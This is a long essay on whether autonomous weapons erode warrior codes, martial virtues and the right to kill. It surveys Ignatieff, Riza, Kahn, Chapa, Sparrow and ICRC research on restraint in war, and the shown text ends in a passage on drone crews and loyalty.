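# The warrior's honor and martial virtue objections to autonomous weapons

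## Ignatieff on honor and restraint among fighters

The warrior's honor and martial virtue objections to autonomous weapons concern what happens to the people and institutions that fight once machines take over the killing, even if the machines obey the law. Much of the discussion draws on two books. Michael Ignatieff's *The Warrior's Honor* (1998) is about the ethnic wars of the 1990s, and *Killing Without Heart* (2013), by the US Air Force officer M. Shane Riza, is about robotic warfare.

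An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the simple example of a sentry gun that a commander switches on and that then fires at whatever moves inside a set area. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defense also qualify, since a human can watch them work but cannot react nearly as fast. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the Geneva organization that promotes the laws of war, reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often under human supervision, and warns that those limits are loosening. The laws of war are the legal rules on conduct in armed conflict, including the duty to spare civilians and those who surrender.

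A remotely piloted aircraft is an armed drone whose human crew chooses and attacks targets from a safe distance. Much of the writing on honor is about these crews, so each argument needs checking before anyone applies it to a weapon without a crew.

The martial virtues are character traits prized in fighters, chiefly courage, loyalty, honor and mercy. In *Virtues and Vices of Military Obedience*, the legal scholar Mark Osiel treats martial honor as a cluster of ordinary virtues applied to soldiering, with the soldier using practical wisdom to judge which should govern in a given case. A warrior code is a set of norms about whom fighters may fight and how, which they hold as part of who they are. In *The Warrior's Code Today*, the military ethicist Shannon French holds that the purpose of such a code is to restrain warriors by marking off the acts that would make them murderers or cowards.

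More familiar objections to autonomous weapons concern the victims or the law. Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, argues that the worst harm will come to people who can neither make such weapons nor defend themselves against them. Lawyers ask whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, and who is responsible when it gets this wrong. Better sensors or clearer liability rules might partly answer these objections, but they would do little to satisfy a critic who complains that nobody with a sense of honor took part in the killing.

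### The wars Ignatieff saw

Ignatieff, a Canadian historian who had left academic life to write and broadcast in London, traveled through Serbia, Croatia, Bosnia, Rwanda, Burundi, Angola and Afghanistan between 1993 and 1997. In the introduction to *El honor del guerrero*, the Spanish edition of the book that resulted, he recalls barefoot boys with Kalashnikovs, paramilitaries in wraparound sunglasses and Taliban fighters who had left their prayer mats beside their rifles, all standing at checkpoints. The book's five essays are mostly about why people in safe countries feel responsible for strangers in dangerous ones, but the essay on the Red Cross is mainly about honor.

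The ICRC was then in trouble. *The Collision of Ethnic War And Humanitarian Principles*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor, recounts that in December 1996 masked men climbed the wall of a Red Cross hospital in Chechnya and murdered six aid workers. The ICRC depends on persuading such men to leave it alone. It stays neutral, and it does not share what it learns with war crimes tribunals because it needs armies' cooperation to reach their prisoners. In Kabul, Ignatieff asked its local director whether women's rights were a humanitarian issue, and the director briskly answered, "Of course not." Ignatieff concluded that the laws of war and human rights are separate. In a Stanley Foundation radio interview, *The Warrior's Honor* (1998), he described the laws of war as the older tradition, which lets people fight but tries to make them fight by rules.

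This leads to the claim for which the book is remembered, that humanitarians do better to address fighters as warriors than as human beings. *Code of Misconduct*, the review in The Nation, quotes the book's reason: "warriors have codes of honor; human beings–qua human beings–have none." The reasoning is practical, since human rights require a militiaman to see an enemy villager as a fellow member of the species, while his own morality extends only to his tribe or nation. To answer an appeal to honor, he only has to live up to something he may already want to be.

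Ignatieff calls warrior's honor both a code of belonging and an ethic of responsibility. Under the code of belonging, a man proves himself in front of other fighters by fighting without fear or deceit, and brave opponents come to respect each other even as they kill each other. The ethic of responsibility concerns how he treats everyone else. Ignatieff writes that wherever people practiced war as an art, warriors distinguished combatants from noncombatants, moral weapons from immoral ones, and decent from barbarous treatment of prisoners and the wounded. The code and the ethic are connected because a fighter who shoots prisoners risks his standing among his peers, which gives him a reason for restraint even without a court to enforce it.

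The same link explains why Ignatieff expected restraint to fail in the 1990s. When a state falls apart, its army and chain of command do too, and the local codes collapse with them. The fighting passes to warlords and to gangs that mix soldiering with banditry. Ignatieff openly doubted his own remedy, asking what a warrior's honor could mean to a ragged orphan with a rifle who lives by looting. He proposed rebuilding the institutions that had carried the codes. He argued that countries at risk needed professional armies under trained leaders more than they needed aid or peacekeepers.

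### From warriors to machines

An argument against autonomous weapons can start from this account of restraint. Laid out step by step, it runs:

1. Restraint in war depends on codes that fighters hold as their own.
2. A machine can hold no code.
3. Written rules cannot fully replace a code.
4. So handing killing to machines removes a source of restraint.

Ignatieff does not draw this inference in *The Warrior's Honor*, which is about men with rifles in collapsing states, and his later writing on Kosovo and drones focuses on risk instead. The argument is a reconstruction from several writers. The political theorist Alex Leveringhaus comes close to its conclusion in a 2017 post on autonomous weapons, quoted in the ICRC's own research, where he warns that technologies of distance may undermine the informal norms that limit violence. French supplies much of the rest, arguing that warriors should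 not hand their moral authority to machines and that "the robot acted alone" must never become an excuse. Yet French holds that war needs no new ethics, and compares simpler autonomous weapons to land mines and guided missiles, which older principles already cover.

The second premise is clearest in how codes affect people. French retells the story of a fighter pilot who commanded a squadron over Tokyo near the end of the Second World War. One of his men broke formation against orders and strafed civilians crowding into a railway station. Back at base nobody would speak to him, and when he died in action two days later, the others were horrified to find that they were glad. An autonomous weapon cannot feel shame at being shunned in this way. The ICRC's *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025) makes the related point that emotions, often blamed for erratic conduct in war, are indispensable to moral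 reasoning and self-control. The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft can feel shame as well as anyone, so the second premise clearly distinguishes such aircraft from autonomous weapons.

The usual authority for the third premise is the military historian John Keegan, whom Ignatieff quotes as saying that honor has no substitute on the battlefield because there are "no policemen at the place where death is done in combat." *This is who we are* (Trew, 2025) takes a second reason from the legal scholar Dale Stephens, which is that many provisions of the laws of war are indeterminate, so whoever applies them has to fill the gap from personal ethics. Keegan's reason concerns the will to obey, so it fits a frightened or vengeful soldier much better than a machine, which follows its program without enforcement. Stephens's reason still applies to machines, because where the rule leaves a decision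 open, a machine has only its designers' guess at the answer.

### What the Red Cross found

The argument depends most on its first premise, a causal claim that researchers can test. The ICRC rejected that premise in a 2004 study and advised teaching the laws of war as a legal and political matter rather than a moral one, reasoning that fighters' values shift with the cause they fight for and that a fighter under orders is not morally autonomous.

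Fourteen years later the organization changed its position. *The Roots of Restraint in War* (Terry and McQuinn, 2018) combines two years of research on four kinds of armed force, from state armies to village cattle guards. Andrew Bell surveyed and interviewed 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers. Other researchers studied two guerrilla movements in Colombia, two jihadi groups in northern Mali, and cattle-keeping fighters in South Sudan.

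One of Bell's experiments compared the influence of honor and law. Australian soldiers had to advise their commander whether to strike a valuable bomb-maker in a residential area, with civilian deaths likely. Some received no further information. Others learned that the legal officer thought the strike unlawful, that most of their unit thought it unethical, or both. Officers responded more than enlisted soldiers to each kind of information, and responded most when they received both. In a related test, support for such a strike fell as more of the soldier's peers opposed it, but fell little further once half the unit was opposed. Across both armies, the threat of punishment under military law mattered a good deal, but informal norms and "army values" mattered more. Terry and McQuinn concluded that law sets the standard and that restraint lasts longer when soldiers come to see an atrocity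 as "not who we are."

That is good support for a modest version of the first premise, that codes matter and work best alongside law. It does not show that restraint depends on codes alone, since the same report cites evidence that US units in Iraq and Afghanistan did less violence to civilians when their officers had received more intensive training in restraint. Codes also weaken under strain. When instructors at Australia's Royal Military College deprived cadets of food and sleep for a week and then invited them to join in simulated unlawful acts, many did.

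The surveys are also limited because they record opinions about imaginary strikes. The ICRC's *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war?* (2024) notes that little systematic quantitative work has tested whether training in the laws of war changes conduct in battle. The evidence is harder still to apply to autonomous weapons. Bell's soldiers were deciding whether to recommend an attack, and people may still make that decision before they release an autonomous weapon, guided by their codes and their comrades' opinions. But the weapon removes the later chance for someone to look at the target and hold fire. French recalls a commander who ended every briefing with "unless it doesn't look right." The experiment did not test how often pilots use this permission to hold fire, and some fail to. Trew cites the US aircrew that destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, although what they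 saw did not match the description of their target.

Ignatieff feared that restraint would vanish with the state, but research on irregular fighters goes against him. Terry and McQuinn found these fighters less chaotic than outsiders suppose. Both Colombian guerrilla movements punished rape with death, and the available data, though incomplete, suggest that their members committed it far less often than the paramilitaries did. In Mali, Ansar Dine listened to the old Islamic judges of Kidal and gave up corporal punishment there, while a rival group with much the same ideology pushed the judges of Gao aside and cut off hands. Dinka and Nuer fighters in South Sudan feared that a wrongful killing would pollute them spiritually. These fighters had codes without a professional army to teach them, so restraint need not vanish with the state. The finding still supports the first premise, because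 the fighters were often held back by a norm they regarded as their own.

### Whom the codes leave out

South Sudan also shows how a code can fail without anyone renouncing it. After especially brutal raids in 2015, leaders of the Nuer fighters redefined the other side's women and children as "government," which meant that fighters owed them no restraint. Ignatieff had already conceded that warrior codes protected only certain people. Chivalry protected Christians, but a knight could treat an infidel as he liked. Trew adds that samurai could lawfully kill social inferiors over an insult, and reports the legal scholar Rachel VanLandingham's argument that knights banned the bow because it let commoners threaten them.

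Honor can also encourage fighting. Osiel notes that because a man can display honor only in a fight, he has an incentive to look for one, and to think a quarrel needs force when patient negotiation might settle it. Osiel contrasts this with the view that soldiers' pessimism is a kind of insurance for citizens inclined to wishful thinking about peace. That pessimism may be useful, but men who value honor still have an incentive to look for a fight.

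The Nation's reviewer argued that Ignatieff, close to despair after Rwanda and Srebrenica, went looking for a sustaining myth and found one in the warrior. The reviewer objected that Ignatieff then slid from "warrior," a figure of nostalgia, to "soldier," a real person with a record. Professional armies carried out the massacres at Nanking, and Ratko Mladic, the Bosnian Serb commander, was a career officer. Ignatieff's state of mind is irrelevant to his argument, but these examples seriously weaken his contrast between honorable regulars and savage irregulars.

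Worse evidence came from one of the armies that Bell had surveyed. An official Australian inquiry, the Brereton Report, found credible evidence of 23 incidents between 2005 and 2016 in which special forces soldiers in Afghanistan unlawfully killed, or had others kill, noncombatants or fighters who were captured or wounded. According to Trew, nobody involved claimed to have thought the killings were legal. The inquiry laid much of the blame on a "warrior culture" spread by a clique of sergeants and corporals, and on misplaced loyalty that kept witnesses quiet. These men still had a code of belonging, but it no longer included an ethic of responsibility.

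French replies that modern forces should keep only the parts of the old codes that fit their present values, which for Americans means the Constitution. Trew would use the laws of war as the test. This is sensible advice for training soldiers, but it changes the argument about machines. If the law is the test of which codes to keep, then a code mainly helps by making people want to do what the law already requires. An autonomous weapon has no wants to correct and no clique of sergeants to influence it. The premises therefore support a narrower conclusion than critics may hope for. The machine removes both human passions and a restraint on them, so the remaining loss is in cases where the rules permit an attack that a decent soldier would refuse to make.

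## Riza's case against robotic warfare and the replies to it

M. Shane Riza, a US Air Force colonel, commanded a fighter squadron in the Iraq war. He worries about a disciplined professional force that no longer has to be present when it kills, whereas Ignatieff worried about fighters who no longer had a code. Reviewing Riza's *Killing Without Heart* for American Diplomacy, Handley quotes the question behind the book, whether technology at some point "robs us of what it means to go to war." According to Handley, Riza does not object to technology itself and accepts that commanders must protect their people, but he objects to replacing those people altogether.

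Riza found most definitions of "robot" inadequate and combined several into his own, which Handley reproduces. For Riza, a robot is any programmable machine with some artificial intelligence and some autonomy that can sense its surroundings and act on them. This covers the remotely piloted Predator as well as autonomous weapons. Riza most fears machines that decide for themselves when and what to attack, but he gives four chapters to impunity, the ability to kill without facing harm in return, and only one to artificial intelligence. A Predator crew in Nevada already has that impunity, so some of his arguments apply to both kinds of weapon and others to only one.

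### The warrior's stake

Riza holds that war is a human activity because warriors risk their own lives. Youra (2013), in *Drones Don't Change a Thing*, a review for War on the Rocks, quotes Riza's comparison with baseball. A pitcher who allows no hits in a whole game has thrown a no-hitter, a rare and celebrated feat. A pitching machine could produce the same score without a contest between people, and Riza asks whether anyone would feel the same awe.

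Unlike sport, war does not benefit from evenly matched sides, as Olsthoorn (2022) points out in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, and a lopsided war may end sooner. He quotes a US admiral who never wanted to see a sailor or marine "in a fair fight." The baseball comparison explains why a machine's victory would earn nobody a medal, but it gives no reason to think the victory wrong. It also fits remotely piloted aircraft badly, since their crews still use skill and judgment even though the enemy cannot reach them. Only autonomous weapons replace the human combatant. Philosophers separately dispute whether the right to kill itself depends on being in danger.

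Riza returned to the subject in a 2014 article in the Journal of Military Ethics, arguing that remotely piloted aircraft and robotic weapons threaten the Air Force's warrior ethos. Chapa and Blair replied in the same journal with *The Just Warrior Ethos* (2016), which presents the view of some who had experienced the new kind of war first-hand. They think Riza misunderstands how these aircraft relate to risk and to military history. Drawing on early just war writers, they propose an ethos based on humility, charity and the view that war is a last resort. In this ethos, a good soldier's reasons and reluctance matter more than the danger he faces.

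Chapa and Blair's reply works well as a defense of Predator crews, who can live up to that ethos. Their standard would still apply to the people who send an autonomous weapon, but it does not justify leaving the choice of target to the machine, which cannot be humble or charitable.

Joseph Chapa, a Predator pilot with an Oxford doctorate in philosophy, developed his side of the argument in a 2022 book, *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* In a review of the book, Kuennen (2023) explains that for Chapa the license to kill comes from defending a community against an unjust threat. On this view, the martial virtues are whatever qualities that defense demands, and they rightly differ between an infantryman at Gettysburg and the sensor operator of a modern drone. The definition is sensible, but if machines could one day defend the community without any fighters, there would be no martial virtues left for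 fighters to have. Chapa, however, expects artificial intelligence to require more training in ethics at every rank.

### Respect and peace

Riza also connects danger with how wars end. Sukman (2014), reviewing *Killing Without Heart* in Joint Force Quarterly, explains that in Riza's view, striking from far away with unmanned machines removes the respect that opponents on a battlefield have for one another. Without that respect the two sides can hardly talk, and without talks they cannot reach a settlement, so the conflict persists. This respect resembles the respect between opponents in Ignatieff's code of belonging.

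Some evidence suggests that people feel contempt for those who attack without risk to themselves. Olsthoorn cites journalists who found that people in the parts of Pakistan under drone attack considered the drones dishonorable and cowardly. A Pakistani Taliban commander claimed that each strike brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families. The commander had reason to exaggerate, and a bereaved family may want revenge whatever weapon killed its relatives.

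Riza's claim that contempt leads to endless war is weaker. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO pilots flew too high for ground forces to threaten them, and none died in combat. Serbia's government still accepted terms after eleven weeks. Governments can make peace because more fighting would do them too much harm, whatever their soldiers think of the enemy's soldiers. Where lost respect does matter, an autonomous weapon is probably worse than a remotely piloted one, because it leaves the enemy no human opponent to respect, even at a distance.

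### Risk inversion

In the publisher's summary of Riza's argument, risk inversion shifts danger from technologically superior combatants to all noncombatants. Youra quotes him calling it "the true revolution in warfare." Some of the danger falls on people who live near the targets, and some returns to the attacker's own country, because an enemy who cannot hit soldiers on the battlefield will look for someone he can reach. Sukman asks whether pilots in Nevada who control aircraft over Pakistan are legitimate targets on their way to work. In a war between states, the pilots generally would be, though their passengers and neighbors would not, because the law lets each side attack members of the other's armed forces even when they are off duty.

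Youra replies that attacks on the homeland are nothing new. Both sides in the Second World War targeted civilians, and the attackers of September 11, 2001 struck both civilian and military sites. This weakens Riza's claim that robots are driving the change, since the September 11 attacks came before the United States had fired a missile from a drone in combat. But the reply does not address the worry that such attacks will become more common when an enemy has nobody else within reach.

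A drone's effect on people near its targets depends on what would have happened without it. Olsthoorn describes Martin Shaw's older notion of risk transfer, in which Western armies spare their own personnel at the expense of local civilians. About 500 civilians died in the Kosovo war, and the ethicist Martin Cook remarked that the bombing, done by manned aircraft, would have been more precise from lower altitudes, at greater risk to the aircrews. A drone can fly lower and slower because no one is aboard, and its crew may see more clearly whom they are about to hit, so it can reduce the danger that Riza says it shifts to civilians. But governments also use drones where they would never send a manned aircraft, as in Pakistan and Yemen, and there, Olsthoorn says, the right comparison is with no attack at all.

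An autonomous weapon could also fly low and slow, but no crew would be studying the pictures. Whether it spared more civilians would depend on its sensors and software. With no crew to ambush on the road, an enemy might instead target commanders, programmers or whoever was easiest to reach.

Riza's argument also assumes that only one side has impunity. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, note that Ukrainian drone pilots work close enough to the front to be in almost constant mortal danger, and that US drone units at forward bases in Afghanistan could come under mortar fire. So risk inversion describes a rich country fighting an enemy who cannot reach its soldiers, but it fits a war between two armies with drones much less well.

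### Whether robots make war easier to start

In Handley's summary, Riza expects autonomous machines to make wars easier for leaders to wage and easier for a public to accept once it believes its own fighters run no risk. Providence's *Moral Hazard* (2016) makes a similar case about drones. Economists speak of moral hazard when people take more risks because someone else will bear the consequences. The essay observes that losing a drone means losing only metal, which is good for pilots but may be bad for the republic.

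Youra doubts this. Americans in 2013 had little appetite for military engagements, with or without drones. A tool can make tactics easy without making policy easy, because people and politics, not technology, determine when and why a country fights.

One can accept that people make the decision to go to war and still think that the prospect of fewer casualties will tempt them. The Brooklyn Rail's *What's Not to Like About Targeted Killings?* (2016) recalls a mandate from 2000 that one-third of US armed aircraft be unmanned by 2010. Its architect, John Warner, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, reasoned that the public had become so intolerant of casualties that the United States would have to nearly eliminate them to use force without overwhelming opposition at home. The essay uses this history to show that technology caught up with policy instead of guiding it, which is close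 to Youra's view. But the history also supports Riza's worry, since a senior politician wanted the machines partly because American deaths were an obstacle to using force.

Making war easier to start is not necessarily bad. A government that would otherwise stand by during a massacre might intervene if its own troops were safe, and the Brooklyn Rail essay concedes that riskless killing seems less troubling when it stops ethnic cleansing. Riza therefore also needs to show that most of the additional wars would be bad. The essay offers some support for this by suggesting that the lack of US casualties helped the government keep its standards for targeted killing secret with little public protest. If voters stop asking questions once their own side is safe, bad wars should become easier to start by a wider margin than good ones, because scrutiny is more likely to prevent bad wars.

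This argument applies almost unchanged to autonomous weapons, because it depends on the absence of casualties rather than on who picks the target. It may even be stronger for them, because the number of trained crews limits the size of a drone campaign, and weapons that choose their own targets would loosen that limit.

### The hesitation of a trained killer

Riza's argument about empathy, by contrast, concerns only machines that act without a crew, because a Predator's crew can hesitate before killing, as a soldier can. In Sukman's account of the argument, robots lack empathy "much as psychopaths do" and feel no guilt at taking a life. A soldier with someone in his sights has to consider more than whether that person is an enemy. He may think of the man's family, the tribal leaders whose help he needs, and whether the death will create more enemies than it removes. Rebecca Grant, a military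 analyst who endorsed Riza's book, describes part of its subject as "the necessary hesitation of the trained killer."

Sukman recommends the book to every national policymaker but faults Riza for leaving out the practical advantages of robots. They do not drive drunk, come home traumatized and beat their families, or draw pensions. Sukman calls these advantages low-level, and most are unrelated to hesitation. Trauma is related, because a machine that feels no guilt has no reason to hold back and does not suffer afterwards. Sparing people that suffering is a moral gain, but it outweighs Riza's argument only if it matters more than the lives that hesitation saves. Estimating how many lives that is requires evidence about mercy in actual fighting.

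Youra replies that killing without heart "isn't that different from killing with heart," because humans still decide when, where, why and how to wage war. That is true of the decision to go to war, but it is less convincing in Sukman's imagined case of a robot killing a family by mistake at a checkpoint. The people who decided why to fight may be far away and know nothing about the family's car.

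### Longbows and crossbows

Youra's most general reply is that weapons were increasing the distance between soldiers and their enemies long before robots. The longbow, the machine gun, the tank and the airplane each did so, as did radar and guided munitions later. Youra grants that robots are an enormous step, but sees no reason why they should harm the warrior ethos more than earlier steps did.

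Riza knows this history, and the Brooklyn Rail essay quotes him calling the wish to kill from farther away "the oldest dream of the second-oldest profession." But the latest stage of an old trend may still change something. Olsthoorn recalls that Machiavelli wrongly thought firearms were not really different from ancient catapults.

The favorite example in this debate is the crossbow, which the Second Lateran Council condemned in 1139. Rebera and Wood cite the ban as evidence that people once thought ranged weapons hateful to God, and argue that soldiers still showed courage, honor and mercy after adopting them. They conclude by analogy that the martial virtues should also survive drones and autonomous weapons.

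The canon is a less clear precedent than it appears in Rebera and Wood, who quote it without the clause that limits it to attacks on Christians. As translated in the Medieval Sourcebook's *Tenth Ecumenical Council*, it forbids the art of slingers and archers "against Christians and Catholics," and the translator thought it referred to a kind of tournament in which men shot on a wager. Marek (2023), in *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, a Polish study of the prohibition, instead takes it to cover the use of both bows and crossbows in combat. Marek finds that it had little effect on medieval armies, that church lawyers held it not to apply in a just war, and that its main purpose was to limit war itself.

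Bows were ancient by 1139, so the council was hardly reacting to a new technology. The episode shows that armies ignore bans on useful weapons, but it is weak evidence about how distance affects honor. A medieval archer could also expect other archers to shoot back. Centuries later, as Olsthoorn notes, British bomber crews kept flying over Germany despite knowing they were unlikely to survive a tour. For most of its history, then, killing at a distance was still dangerous for the killer. We can therefore learn little from the long trend Youra describes about killing with impunity, which is Riza's main complaint.

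### From distance to judgment

Even if history did settle the matter for drones, it might not settle it for autonomous weapons. The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012) argues that battlefield robots are not distance weapons in the traditional sense. A cruise missile can correct its course, but its only purpose is to destroy a target, whereas a robot can stand in for a soldier because nobody has to decide in advance what it will do once it arrives. Crootof (2018), in *Limits of Analogy*, argues similarly that legal rules made for other entities cannot simply be extended to autonomous weapons. By contrast, Rebera and Wood treat drones and autonomous weapons together as technologies that radically reduce risk, and expect changes of degree in risk to bring only changes of degree in ethics.

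Their reasoning works for risk, which both technologies reduce. But an autonomous weapon also changes who makes the choice, and Chapa's "judgment gap" is a useful measure of that change. The gap is the distance between the point where a person applies judgment and the effects of that judgment. A drone crew may be 7,000 miles from the target, but the gap is small because the crew watches the target almost in real time and makes the final decision to fire. A review from the Independent Institute quotes Chapa as saying that these aircraft have "tremendously reduced visual distances." Kuennen reports several cases in which crews used what they saw to challenge questionable requests from troops on the ground or officers at a desk.

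By this measure the drone reverses part of the trend that began with the bow, since its crew can see far more than an artilleryman firing over a hill. Chapa warns that systems using artificial intelligence may widen the gap between soldier and target again. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Is Remote Warfare Moral* quotes him as saying it would be a mistake to trust machines "to act as our surrogates in the pursuit of the good." Although Chapa defends remote warfare against Riza, he shares some of Riza's concern about autonomous weapons.

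*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) answers the objection that it is wrong to speak of machines making choices. It argues that the complaint requires only that a machine take over a role people had understood to rest on human judgment, not that it decide as a human does. Pope Leo XIV also insists on human judgment. According to the US bishops' conference, his encyclical teaches that lethal force must remain under "self-aware, responsible human control" and that nobody may delegate it to automated processes. The canon of 1139 dealt with whom an archer shot at and assumed that the archer was human.

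The judgment gap also varies in size. It is narrow when an officer releases a weapon against radars in a small patch of sea for ten minutes, and very wide when a weapon spends a week searching a city for people to attack. The land mine is older than either weapon and can kill years after the soldier who laid it has gone home. Autonomous weapons therefore have some precedent, but the mine is a closer precedent than the longbow.

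Handley reports that Riza wants an international forum to set limits on armed unmanned platforms, and advisory boards to bring ethics into scientific development. The forum would be modeled on the process behind the 1997 Ottawa treaty banning antipersonnel mines, which a group of willing states negotiated without waiting for the great powers. The treaty outlaws mines that go off when a person comes near or touches them, but allows those that a soldier sets off by remote command. Applied to robots, the same distinction would allow the remotely piloted Predator and ban many autonomous weapons, so it is narrower than the limits Riza proposed. The position the ICRC adopted in October 2025 also covers only autonomous weapons. Owuamanam reports that the organization wants binding rules that prohibit the unpredictable ones and strictly regulate the rest.

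## Whether courage and the right to kill require personal risk

Critics of killing from safety tend to argue both that a person who kills without facing danger shows no courage and that such a person has no right to kill. These are separate claims. A police marksman on a rooftop may need little courage to shoot a gunman who is about to murder a hostage, but he has the right to fire. A bank robber who shoots his way past armed guards has no such right, even though he may be very brave.

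Fighters differ widely in how much danger they face. An infantry soldier can shoot and be shot. A Ukrainian drone pilot near the front risks being killed by artillery, but usually not by the man he is targeting. A drone crew in Nevada attacks targets on another continent from a base the enemy has little hope of reaching. The operator of an autonomous weapon switches it on and may be asleep or busy with something else when it selects a target and fires.

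### The paradox of riskless warfare

Riskless warfare is fighting in which one side can kill while its own fighters face almost no physical danger. Paul Kahn, a legal scholar at Yale, set out the moral problem in a 2002 article, *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare*. Soldiers kill people who have done them no personal wrong, and in civilian life we would call that murder. Kahn's argument about why war is different, and when it stops being different, runs:

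1. A soldier may kill an enemy soldier because each threatens the other, so each acts in self-defense.
2. If one side's fighters are no longer in danger, they are not defending themselves, and their license to kill lapses.
3. Every army nevertheless tries to put its own fighters out of danger while keeping the enemy in it.
4. So an army that fully succeeds destroys the moral basis of its own killing.

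In a later draft paper, *Imagining Warfare* (2011), Kahn writes that "it is the willingness to die that creates the license to kill." He compares war to a duel, in which each man accepts the other's attack by exposing himself to it. The idea also explains why soldiers must spare an enemy who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, since he no longer threatens them. Kaempf's *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* extends the explanation to civilians, because a soldier cannot claim self-defense against an unarmed person. Much of the argument's appeal is that a single principle seems to cover combatants, prisoners and civilians.

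Kahn concludes that a side that faces no risk must turn from warfare to policing, under different rules and institutions. Simpson (2015), in *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry*, explains that an air force at war may bomb an enemy outpost whose soldiers are threatening nobody at that moment, whereas police officers may kill only to stop an imminent threat to someone's life and must otherwise make arrests.

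### Ignatieff on Kosovo and drones

Ignatieff's work on the problem began with NATO's 1999 air campaign. In *Future War* (2000), he called Kosovo "the first war to be real for one side only." *Virtual War*, his book on the conflict, contrasts it with traditional war, in which both sides had to kill or be killed, and compares war without that equality to "a turkey shoot."

Ignatieff's argument resembles Kahn's, but he drew a different conclusion. In an essay for Prospect, also called *Virtual war* (2000), he worried mainly about voters. With no conscription and little economic cost, citizens of NATO countries watched the war as spectators, and he feared, as Riza later did, that they would consent too easily to the next one. He still defended the intervention, arguing that if the West had refused to use force, it would have weakened the principle that states may not massacre their own citizens.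 He also wanted future interventions to be more decisive. These positions are hard to reconcile with the view that NATO's pilots had no right to kill.

Ignatieff's later writing on drones is also about consequences. *Ignatieff Attributes Problems of Political Culture to the Use of Technology*, in The American Conservative, quotes him warning that a country that perfects killing individuals by drone had better limit itself to genuine enemies, or its own population will face the same treatment. He also said that virtual war had achieved little in Kosovo, Libya and Afghanistan. The article replies that the war in Afghanistan involved large ground forces, and that weak institutions explain the troubles in Kosovo and Libya better than the choice of weapons does. It also considers drone attacks on the United States unlikely, because no neighbor would lend an enemy a base. The point about institutions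 is a good one, but the point about bases is less convincing since June 2025, when Ukraine hid drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bomber bases there. Ignatieff's warning about imitation applies at least as well to autonomous weapons.

### Other grounds for the right to kill

Kahn's first premise leaves unclear whose risk counts. He grants that an army may target a cook behind the lines as well as an infantryman, although the cook threatens hardly anyone. The threat must then come from the enemy force as a whole. Kaempf similarly looks for mutual danger at the "overall strategic level." On that reading, a drone crew in Nevada keeps its right to kill as long as enough of its compatriots are in danger elsewhere. By Kaempf's count, 40 US soldiers died in Afghanistan between October 2001 and March 2002, eight of them in combat. It would be strange if a pilot's right to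 bomb a Taliban position depended on whether that death toll was high enough.

The premise also leaves out the defense of other people. Serbian paramilitaries in Kosovo posed no danger to a pilot at high altitude, but they were murdering Albanian civilians. If it is permissible to kill a murderer to save his victim, it is permissible even when the rescuer is in no danger.

Many philosophers therefore base the right to kill on the target's liability, meaning that he has done something to lose his ordinary protection against attack. *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, a review essay, describes two versions. Michael Walzer holds that people lose that protection when they become a threat to others' lives, so soldiers on both sides may kill each other. Jeff McMahan rejects this equality in *Killing in War* (2009), arguing that a soldier who resists an unjust invasion has done nothing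 to lose his right to life, while the invader has. Neither version requires the attacker to share the danger.

Simpson argues that a form of Kahn's paradox remains even under McMahan's theory. If technology makes an unjust aggressor almost harmless, killing him is no longer necessary for self-defense. The argument seems right where the only people under threat are the well-protected soldiers of a great power. It does not apply to a case like Kosovo, where the aggressor was nearly harmless to the pilots but deadly to the villagers.

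Simpson also doubts Kahn's remedy. Suppose an aggressor's army has camped near the border but has not yet attacked. A state restricted to policing could only wait for the attack or send people to make arrests, and the enemy soldiers would probably fight rather than be arrested. Policing would therefore put the stronger side back in danger, even though its safety was the reason for policing. Simpson answers that technologically enhanced soldiers might one day make such arrests safely, and that the duty to police would then return.

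The same reasoning extends to robots, which could approach an enemy position, demand surrender and wait to see whether anyone fired, without risking a human life. So if safety has moral consequences, one of them may be a duty to hold back for longer. Some lawyers think the law already requires attackers to capture an enemy fighter when doing so would pose no meaningful risk to them. *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* (Corn, Blank and colleagues, 2013) rejects this claim and maintains that the law allows lethal force as a first resort until the fighter is out of action. If that is right, the duty to hold back is at most a moral one.

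### The duty to avoid needless risk

In *Moral Predators* (2010), Bradley Strawser argues that states have a duty to use drones when doing so protects their own personnel. His reason is that a commander with a just aim must not order someone into lethal danger unless the danger helps achieve the aim in a way that safer means could not. A pilot who flew over the target only to give the enemy a fair chance would risk his life without advancing that aim.

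Strawser's principle applies only if the safer method is no less just, so it supports autonomous weapons only in some circumstances. The Nevada crew is already safe, and letting the aircraft choose its own targets would not make them safer. The Ukrainian pilot has much more to gain, because a drone that found its own target might allow him to leave the front. That is a serious reason to use the weapon, provided it attacks the right people. If it kills more civilians than the pilot would have, the principle does not support using it.

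These replies considerably weaken the claim that the right to kill requires personal risk. For the infantry soldier, mutual risk and liability usually support the same conclusion. In the other three cases, the target's liability matters more than the attacker's safety. An autonomous weapon's target can be liable, just as a crew's target can, though someone still has to make sure that it is.

### Sparrow on courage, loyalty and honor

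The claim that killing from safety takes no courage is harder to dismiss. In 2013 the US defense secretary, Leon Panetta, announced a medal for drone operators that would have outranked the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart. The Pentagon canceled it after an outcry. Sparrow (2015), in *Drones, courage, and military culture*, takes the episode as a sign that many people do not believe these operators are really at war.

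The philosopher Robert Sparrow defended something close to that view in *War without virtue?* (2013), a chapter about remotely piloted aircraft that explicitly sets autonomous weapons aside. He describes courage as the ability to face and overcome fear, and argues that a crew on another continent has nothing physical to fear. He accepts that artillery crews and bomber pilots may also be fairly safe, but notes that their guns can explode and their aircraft can crash.

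Loyalty involves a willingness to bear risks and make sacrifices. Soldiers in combat need it from one another because each depends on the others to stay alive. Drone crews do not depend on their colleagues for survival. They can still be loyal to their service by working long hours or turning down better-paid jobs, but civilian employees can show the same loyalty to their employers.

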